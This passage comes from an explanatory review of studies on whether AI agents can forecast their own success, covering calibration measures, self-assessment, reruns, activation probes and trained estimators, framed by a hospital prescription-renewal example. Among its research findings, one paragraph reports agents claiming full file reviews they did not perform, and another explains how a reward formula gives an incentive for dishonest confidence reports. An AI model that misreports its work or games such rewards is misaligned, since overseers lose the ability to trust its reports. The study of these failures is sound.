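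The lazy forecaster from the first section, which always states the overall success rate, would have done better for every model and every prompt in the study. For GPT-5.2-Codex, its Brier score is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the predictions made after the work. Someone has to count past successes to know the overall rate, but a hospital would need those counts anyway to find out whether it can trust the agent's estimates.

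Oddly, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made with the patch in view, but the evidence is weak. None of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The earlier estimates did better for all three models, but if each comparison were equally likely to go either way, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The three comparisons also used the same tasks, so they are not independent.

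Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws an agent's attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it couldn't confirm the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed. This case fits the explanation, though one could probably find others that fit the opposite one.

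To get estimates during the work, the researchers showed the second agent the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run's steps. Average confidence fell as the runs went on, from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude and from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT. This drop carried almost no information about whether a run would succeed. The average for runs that later succeeded stayed within five points of the average for runs that later failed, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful and failing runs about equally often. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

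### Looking for bugs, or just lowering the numbers

The bug-hunting prompt gave the best calibration of the prompts tested. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The search for bugs sometimes clearly worked. One failed patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and was 85% confident in it. The reviewer that looked for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the field again, and was 25% confident.

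But a prompt can also improve calibration without helping the agent identify bad patches. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time and predicts 73%, any instruction that makes it less confident will bring its predictions closer to the truth. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the prompt lowered the estimates for successful and failed patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by nearly the same amount, 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones. They fell by 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and by 8 and 16 for Claude. For these two models the search seems to have identified bad patches, although neither difference is statistically significant.

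Simple rescaling can produce an equal drop with less work. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces each score s with 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)) and chooses the numbers a and b to fit past outcomes. Suppose an agent gives 0.9 to half its runs and 0.6 to the other half, and those halves succeed 40% and 30% of the time. Platt scaling turns 0.9 into 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.3. The scores are now calibrated, but their order is the same, so AUROC does not change.

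For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug-hunting prompt. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled scores probably all sit near 35%, close to the lazy forecaster's. Unlike the prompt, rescaling also needs past runs with known outcomes.

For the metformin patient, a reviewing model that searches for faults could find one, because the date of the kidney test is in the record of the run. These tests covered only code, so they don't show whether a model would notice the date.

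Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave the best AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the most overconfident estimates. Asking several models did not protect against wrong predictions. Before the work, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Token probabilities, reruns and self-assessment compared

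Bouchard and Chauhan tested all three of the older sources of confidence on the same models and tasks. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether agents call software tools correctly, and the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across the twenty combinations of model and task set.

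To get one confidence score per run, the researchers first scored each turn using only the token probabilities of the action (a tool call or a message to the user), leaving out any reasoning before it. They then combined the turn scores. If the five turns of a renewal score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, the run scores 0.95 using the first turn, 0.99 using the last, 0.87 using the mean and 0.60 using the minimum. The minimum suits tasks where one bad step makes the whole run fail, while the last turn reflects everything the agent has learned.

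The choice of rule mattered a lot, and no rule was consistently reliable. With the minimum of the per-turn geometric means, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was 0.72 on the retail tasks but 0.24 on the telecom tasks. A score of 0.24 is worse than chance, meaning that runs with higher confidence failed more often. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, using whole-action probabilities, the mean gave 0.73 and the first turn 0.23. Of the 240 AUROCs in the main comparison, 91 were below 0.5. Many of those could be due to chance, but in 21 cases the whole confidence interval was below 0.5. A hospital that chose its rule based on someone else's results could send the wrong runs to its pharmacists.

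To measure agreement, the researchers ran each task once with randomness switched off and three more times with some randomness. They compared the reruns with the first run in several ways:

- *Final message.* A small language model estimates whether the closing messages contradict each other.
- *Actions.* One score compares only the first action. Others compare the sets of tools used, how often the agent used each, or their order.
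- *Outcome.* A separate model reads two full runs and judges whether they led to the same result, without being told whether either was correct.

The set comparison divides the number of tools that both runs used by the number that either used. If the renewal agent reads the record, checks interactions, computes a dose, writes the order and messages the pharmacy, and a rerun requests a laboratory test instead of checking interactions, the runs share four of six actions and score 0.67. None of the action scores uses what the agent passed to each tool, so orders for 500 mg and 1,000 mg would count as identical. The outcome judge receives those details. On 1,365 pairs of runs whose equivalence could be determined from the final database, 88% of those the judge called equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs.

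The model assessed itself in two ways, each time given its instructions, the list of tools and the run up to the agent's last action. The first was the true-or-false question described earlier, with the probability of "true" taken as the confidence. The second asked the model to guess, yes or no, whether the agent had succeeded and to give the probability that this guess was right, so a "no" with probability 0.8 became a confidence of 0.2. The prompts defined partial completion and skipped confirmations as failures.

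| Source of confidence | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best score | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs, six text comparisons | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Judged agreement on the outcome | Three more runs, three calls to a judge | 0.69 | 0.87 |

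These averages are optimistic because they use each source's best-performing score for each model and task set, chosen after the results were known. This helps sources with more scores to choose from. Self-assessment had only two scores and agreement on actions had four, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.71 is little evidence that one source is better than the other. Token probabilities did poorly even though they had the most scores to choose from.

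Self-assessment performs best for the compute it uses. On BFCL, the true-or-false version had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model. It did much worse on the airline tasks, where its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Task success doesn't seem to explain this range, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

Agreement was often strongest on those airline tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, judged agreement scored 0.87, compared with 0.43 for the better self-assessment score. Of the five models, this was the only one for which agreement had a statistically clear advantage over self-assessment.

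Agreement between runs is a poor sign of success when an agent keeps failing in the same way. Across the τ²-bench tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs where only one did, and 40% of pairs where both failed. Agreement is a good sign of success if failures are rare. But GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance.

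Final messages are a poor basis for comparing runs, partly because agents misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent didn't read every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Three reruns could therefore all end with "I have checked for interactions" even if none of them had checked.

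Rerunning only the next step would take less computation than rerunning the whole task, and it would be safer because the agent doesn't have to carry out the extra actions. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, sampling five possible next actions at each point of a recorded run. The best AUROC was 0.59, from 50 tasks with only 12 successes. Much of the value of rerunning a whole task probably comes from seeing where a different choice leads, which sampling only the next action doesn't show.

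Long runs fail more often, so the researchers also ranked runs by their number of turns, with shorter runs first. On the airline tasks, this ranking did better than every confidence score for three of the five models. For MiniMax-M3, the turn count had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best confidence score. The samples are too small to conclude that the turn count is better, but a confidence score that requires three extra runs should clearly outperform it.

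### Confidence at every step

The number of turns and all the scores in that comparison were available only at the end of a run, too late to stop an order. Lin and colleagues tested how good a model's running estimate of success is, and whether it adds information beyond the number of steps taken so far.

Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, extends the ordinary ECE. Each step of each run serves as a checkpoint. The researchers pair the confidence stated there with the final outcome of the run, group the pairs by confidence, and compute

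Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |sₘ − cₘ|,

where n is the total number of checkpoints, nₘ the number in group m, sₘ the share of those whose runs succeeded, and cₘ their average confidence. A run with three steps contributes three pairs with the same outcome. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question to search for articles and give an answer. At each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The checkpoint calibration error of 0.125 looks tolerable, but the figures for individual steps look much worse.

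| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated confidence | Runs that succeeded | Gap in points | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

The model was underconfident at first and badly overconfident later. Pooling the steps hides this because errors in opposite directions cancel within a confidence group, and because there are too few late steps to affect the result much. For instance, average confidence was similar at the first and sixth steps (49% and 45%), but the success rates were 66% and 13%. When these checkpoints are grouped together, average confidence is 49% and the success rate is 63%, so the group looks underconfident even though the model was badly overconfident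 in the fifteen runs at the sixth step.

Recalibrating on the pooled data makes the problem harder to see. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts scores to match past outcomes without reversing their order. It cut the pooled error to 0.028 but widened the gap at step six from 32 to 41 points. The gap probably widened because most scores of about 45% came from early steps, where most runs with such scores went on to succeed. The adjustment therefore raised every score near 45%, including those from runs that had almost used up their steps.

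The comparison forecaster used only the step number. The researchers fitted it to other runs with logistic regression, so its forecast at step four, for example, was in effect an estimate of how often runs that reach step four succeed. They withheld the run's eventual length because it would have leaked information about the outcome. Of the runs that finished in three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

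| Model and task | Runs | Checkpoint error, stated confidence | Checkpoint error, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number and gave less accurate probabilities, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, which allow up to 50 steps, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Failing runs there tend to continue to the limit, while successful ones finish early. Llama's runs with higher stated confidence were less likely to succeed. Recalibration brought its checkpoint error below 0.001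 and its AUROC to 0.50, which is what always predicting the average success rate would achieve.

The researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. It answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 66% before, but its checkpoint error was nearly twice as high, at 0.248. Its stated confidence still ranked runs better than the step number did, and the difference remained significant after the correction. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number provided almost no information. Whether asking the agent adds information therefore depends on the task and the model, and a hospital would have to measure it on its own renewals.

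Agents were overconfident at late checkpoints in all four experiments. Their stated confidence there exceeded the success rate by 29 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 61 for Gemini, 42 for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 for Llama. The Gemini figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which concerns agents trained to state their confidence, adds that a pooled score also mixes task difficulty with real foresight.

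On ALFWorld, the models also stated their confidence in each action, which was too low on average from start to finish. So at the late steps, the same model underrated its actions and overrated its chance of completing the task. Step confidence still gave no warning of the first mistake, where both models stated more than 84% confidence in their action on average. This mistake came about a third of the way through the affected runs for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to finishing as it had been before the mistake, measured by the number of steps still needed. But at most one in ten succeeded, because the detour had used up too much of the step limit.

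### Why falling confidence can still be overconfident

Results for estimates made during a run seem to conflict. Kaddour and colleagues found that doubt grew as runs went on and that Claude was underconfident by the last checkpoint, but Lin and colleagues found growing overconfidence.

Much of the conflict between the two studies may come from how they chose checkpoints. Kaddour and colleagues used fractions of each run. Every run has a point at which it is 75% complete, so the same 100 tasks appear at each checkpoint and the success rate stays fixed. Lin and colleagues used the step number, so a late checkpoint includes only runs that haven't finished, and many of those are going badly. In the HotpotQA table, average confidence falls after the third step, from 84% to 45%, but the success rate of the remaining runs falls further. For monitoring, the step number is more realistic, because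 nobody knows that a run is 75% complete until it ends.

Self-assessment also did much better on BFCL than on SWE-bench Pro. This may be because a wrong tool call is often visible in the run's record, whereas a faulty patch can look correct until someone tests it. The models and prompts also differed, so the results don't establish the cause.

The studies are large enough to establish only some of their results. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 22% has a standard error of about four points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between that rate and Gemini's average prediction of 77%. How well the predictions rank successes above failures is harder to measure, because Gemini had only 22 successes to compare with its failures, and the study's intervals are too wide to distinguish one prompt from another. In eight of the twenty combinations Bouchard and Chauhan tested, there were fewer than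 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and the researchers advise against ranking individual scores in those cases. Their broader result, that every source fails somewhere, doesn't depend on close comparisons.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models still have this problem. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, judge completed runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks covered programming (SWE-bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long jobs that require specialized skills (SkillsBench), excluding the easier problems. When asked directly for the chance of success, GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECE of 0.20, 0.58 and 0.46 on the three sets, and an AUROC of 0.57, 0.50 and 0.54. The first two sets had 900 and 975 runs, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the poor ranking there.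 GPT-5.6 Sol was judging other models' runs, so this is not strictly a test of self-assessment.

Agents also still overestimate their chances of success when asked before taking any action. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with a larger one, GLM-5.2, on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on the two sets, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

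Agents show the same weakness when they predict how long they will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents for a forecast in minutes before they rebuilt a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, but it gave a similar forecast for almost every task, while its runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes. A forecast of time or success that is accurate only on average is of little help in judging a particular task. GPT-5.5 also tended to predict about 90 minutes, but it took 17.5 minutes on average.

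King and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training. A model splits the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims. For a prescription renewal, these might be that the dose suits the patient's current kidney function and that the old prescription is no longer active. The model then searches the run for evidence and marks each item as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. Finally, it estimates a probability for each claim separately, and the method multiplies these probabilities. An eighteen-month-old kidney test ought to leave the first claim unverified, which would lower the overall probability even if every step of the run looked free of errors.

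With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, this reduced ECE from 0.18 to 0.09 on the programming tasks, from 0.49 to 0.13 on the office workflows and from 0.41 to 0.11 on the long jobs. It cost between $0.04 and $0.07 per run. In a separate comparison, a model that listed all the claims but then gave a single overall number still had an ECE of 0.35, while scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores brought it to 0.10.

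King and colleagues report that the gains hold up after temperature scaling, which rescales confidence using a single adjustable number. This is some evidence that the gains are not just another case of lowering confidence, which multiplication does by itself. However, the method did not reliably improve ranking. For runs by Claude Opus 4.7, it reduced ECE from 0.19 to 0.11 compared with asking directly, but AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54. A hospital using the method with that model would better estimate how many renewals will fail, but would be worse at identifying which ones.

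## Experiments on trained estimators of success

A hospital that has recorded several hundred renewals and whether each went well can use those records to train an estimator of success. Researchers have fitted small statistical models to features of the run and to the numbers inside the language model, and have also retrained agents to state better probabilities. These estimates are usually better than untrained self-reports, but some of the advantage comes from recognizing long runs and hard tasks rather than noticing that a run is going wrong.

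### Features of the run

At Salesforce, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which condenses the token probabilities of a whole run into 48 numbers:

- Nineteen describe how confidence changes, such as the average change between steps and the largest drop.
- Fourteen describe the first and last steps.
- Ten describe how much the probabilities vary within steps, and whether that variation is steady over the run.
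- Five describe the run's shape, meaning the number of steps and how many tokens the agent wrote in them.

Suppose the average token probabilities in the five steps of a renewal are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. The average change from one step to the next is only 0.01, but the largest drop is 0.30, and HTC uses both.

Logistic regression then turns the 48 features x into a probability, using the formula of Platt scaling with a weight w for each feature:

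confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)).

With 48 weights and a few hundred runs, the method can closely match the known outcomes by chance, so it adds a penalty for large weights. One version penalizes the squares of the weights and keeps every feature. The other penalizes their absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. This second version kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark, and usually did better than the first.

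Zhang and colleagues collected up to 500 runs on each of eight benchmarks and tested each calibrator on runs that weren't used to fit it. A judge model labelled the answers right or wrong, and its labels matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample. The table shows results for the calibrator version with fewer features on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

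| Benchmark | Measure | Stated confidence | Last step's token probabilities, after temperature scaling | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| SimpleQA | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| GPQA | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HLE | ECE | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| HLE | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

ECE on HLE dropped sharply, but AUROC barely changed. The usual form of temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, and the agents evidently succeeded on far fewer than half of these questions. HTC can learn a low success rate, but so can the lazy forecaster. The other two benchmarks are better evidence for HTC, since its AUROC there was 0.05 to 0.06 above the best untrained score.

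HTC's simplicity seems to be an advantage. With 100 to 400 training runs from SimpleQA, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks and other more flexible methods. HTC also improved on untrained scores for all six language models tested, and in a second, more elaborate agent framework.

How well a fitted calibrator works on new tasks depends on how similar they are to the tasks it was fitted on. On HotpotQA, a calibrator fitted on SimpleQA had the same AUROC as one fitted on HotpotQA (0.73) and a slightly lower ECE. On GPQA, the SimpleQA calibrator had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for one fitted on GPQA. A calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, ranked HLE runs exactly as well as one fitted on HLE, but its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03. Presumably its estimates reflected how often agents succeed on MMLU-Pro and so were too high for HLE's much harder questions.

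Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general calibrator on seven benchmarks together and tested it on the eighth, GAIA. Its ECE was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 from a calibrator fitted on GAIA's own 165 tasks, but its AUROC was lower (0.65 compared with 0.69). So data from other benchmarks can help with calibration when the target benchmark has few tasks, though an ECE of 0.12 is still a sizeable error.

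### The model's internal activations

Before a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These might contain information about success that the probabilities leave out. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested this on three small open coding models, using tasks involving Linux commands (Bash), database queries (SQL) and Python functions.

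Their action probe reads the final layer's activations at the last token of each action, just before the environment executes it. For the largest model, this gives 5,120 numbers per action. The method averages them over the run's actions, compresses the result to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. It leaves out the closing "submit" command so that the probe can't simply learn how successful runs tend to end.

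A second estimator uses the movement of the activations instead of their position. Its 28 features describe how far the activations shift as the agent goes from observation to reasoning, action and feedback, and how direct their path is.

Mammen and colleagues compared both with HTC and with a rescaled average of the token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC in all nine settings.

| Model and task | Success rate | Token probabilities | Run features (HTC) | Movement of activations | Action probe |
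|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 34% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 23% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
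| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 36% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The action probe beat the run features in eight of the nine settings. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, had only 200 tasks and about 45 successes, so that result may be noise. The movement features were no better than HTC on average, at 0.70 each, which suggests that the useful information is in the activations at the moment of action.

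The methods ranked differently on calibration. The rescaled token probabilities had the lowest ECE in four settings, including DeepSeek on Bash. Their ECE there was 0.006, but their AUROC was below 0.5, so they did no better than the lazy forecaster, who predicts the average success rate every time.

The probe takes a tiny fraction of a second per action, and Mammen and colleagues present it as a monitor that could stop an agent before it acts. But the score they tested averages over all the actions of a finished run. They didn't report how well the score works after two or three steps, when a warning would be most useful.

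### Rewarding honest probabilities

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara retrained the agent itself. After each action, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) writes the probability that the run will eventually succeed. Once the outcome Y is known, 1 for success and 0 for failure, each stated confidence c earns a reward of

1 − (c − Y)².

The subtracted part is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

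p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and the expected reward is highest when c = p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it states 0.3, and 0.43 if it states 0.9. Without the square, the reward would be 1 − |c − Y|. Stating 0.3 would then earn 0.58 on average and stating zero would earn 0.70, so the agent would do best to say it was certain to fail.

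Hathidara first trained on recorded runs from three simulated environments. On held-out runs, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld's text games, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop, an imitation online shop. The WebShop figure depends on about 20 successful steps. Six different reward formulas, including absolute error, gave similar AUROCs on WebShop (0.82 to 0.88), while training without any reward for confidence gave 0.56. These results don't show that the absolute-error formula, which rewards dishonest confidence reports, is harmless, because AUROC measures only ranking.

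Average token entropy, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.74 on ALFWorld, 0.67 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop. Training greatly improved the agent's stated confidence, but on ALFWorld that confidence still ranked steps less well than the untrained model's token entropy.

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Hathidara acknowledges that much of that improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores, 0.044 to 0.054, were no better than the lazy forecaster's would have been at the same success rates. The agents did slightly better than the lazy forecaster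 in the first three steps of each run.

Two versions of the live training also added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to the reward to discourage extreme answers, so the reward no longer favored honest estimates. With this term and the plain squared error, an agent with a true chance p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. For example, an agent with a 6% chance should state 19%. The agent trained this way stated 16% on average, which suggests that the added term caused much of its remaining calibration error.

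### When "late" means "failing"

The agent completes 20% of its tasks, but only 6% of its steps belong to successful runs because failing attempts tend to continue to the step limit, which here was 30. Failing attempts showed the same tendency in the ALFWorld runs that Lin and colleagues studied.

Suppose one run succeeds after 8 steps and another fails after 30, and an estimator's score depends only on the step number, falling with each step. AUROC compares every step of the successful run with every step of the failed one, which gives 8 × 30 = 240 pairs. The estimator ranks 204 of them correctly and ties on 8, so its AUROC is 208/240, or 0.87, with ties counted as half. But it gives both runs the same score at each of the first eight steps, so it could not be used during those steps to predict which run would fail.

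In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld, 0.86 on TextWorld and 0.80 on WebShop. It beat the trained confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Hathidara then subtracted the part of the confidence that step number and length could predict. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.63 on ALFWorld, 0.68 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop, compared with about 0.5 before training. So the agent had learned something besides step number and length, but not much on ALFWorld.

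HTC has a similar weakness. On 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 features together had an AUROC of 0.84, and the five that describe the run's shape reached 0.78 alone.

A rule that long runs fail may not hold in a new setting. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, run length was only a weak signal of success. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 coding runs and found that an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when they compared different agents on the same task.

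In the renewal example, run length could be a misleading sign of success. An agent that notices the old kidney value, orders a new test and waits for the result has a longer run than one that accepts the old value. An estimator trained on a benchmark like ALFWorld might give the careless run a higher probability of success.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Even an estimator that ignores length can score well without detecting failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and uses the task's failure rate as its risk score has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. It gives every attempt at the same task the same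 score, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

Ordinary evaluations can hardly detect the difference. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

A(pooled) = w × A(same task) + (1 − w) × A(different tasks),

where w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same agent on the same task. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.0007. An estimator that went from guessing to perfection at telling apart attempts at the same task would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

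This probably affects HTC's pooled result too. Its AUROC is 0.84 on the seven benchmarks combined, but ranges from 0.64 to 0.82 on the individual benchmarks. The calibrator could gain some of that difference by detecting which benchmark a run came from.

Differences in difficulty between tasks also affect probes' scores. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activations predicted eventual failure with an AUROC of 0.86 and 0.81 for two models after one round of TextCraft, a crafting game. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted probes to two other models that had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. After one to ten turns, the probes' AUROC for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task averaged 0.51 for both models. The same activations identified almost perfectly which software project the task came from. For one model, the researchers calculated that they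 could have detected a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, so a weaker signal remains possible. Mammen and colleagues ran each task only once, so their results can't show how much of their probe's success came from recognizing hard tasks.

Hathidara's live experiment did include repeated attempts at the same task, so it could hold the task fixed, and then both the task and the step number. The table gives the AUROC on ALFWorld for the first three steps, except in the last row, which covers all steps.

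| What the comparison allows | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful step against any failing step | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Only differences between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Only attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Only attempts at the same task, at the same step | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Before training, the agent had a modest ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones within the same task, and training did not detectably improve it. The gain came from recognizing earlier which tasks it would fail. The within-task comparisons are imprecise because only 15 to 20 tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt. On TextWorld, the within-task AUROC improved in the first three steps, by 0.07 on the tasks shared by both agents. But a control agent trained only to use the right format did about as well there, so the confidence reward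 may not have caused the improvement.

An estimator that only recognizes hard tasks is still useful. A hospital could use it to send patients with messy records straight to a pharmacist, but not to decide whether a particular prescription renewal for an ordinary patient has gone wrong.

### Where attempts do separate

The within-task signal gets stronger as a run goes on. In 80,036 coding runs by Llama 3 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. The signal was also stronger for weaker agents. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so better agents may fail in ways that are harder to spot.

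In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) give the strongest evidence that a trained classifier can separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. They ran each task 50 times and converted every action and reply into numbers that represent its meaning. Then they fitted a separate classifier for each task on about 33 labelled runs. On complete runs left out of the fitting, the best classifier had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences in task difficulty can't contribute to these scores, because only runs of the same task are compared.

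These results are compatible with the weak ones above because the classifiers were given whole runs and were trained on labelled attempts at the same task, while the early monitors had to judge unfamiliar tasks from a few steps. Gill and colleagues also built a model that learns across tasks and then needs only a few labelled attempts at a new one. It worked on runs by unfamiliar models but did no better than an untrained version on unfamiliar benchmarks.

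Their weakest results were on the medical benchmark, AgentClinic, where an agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. The best classifiers reached 0.77 to 0.85 on complete runs, and predictions during a run were close to chance. The researchers think this is because the model often reaches the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so its visible steps don't show whether it is right. They had already excluded most scenarios because removing the tests made no clear difference in them.

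Choosing a dose could be similar. The stale kidney test is more hopeful, because attempts that order a new test visibly differ from those that don't. But a real patient's request arrives only once, so without a safe copy of its systems for repeated attempts, the hospital would have to treat all metformin renewals as one task and accept that some patients are harder than others.

### Labels, access and change

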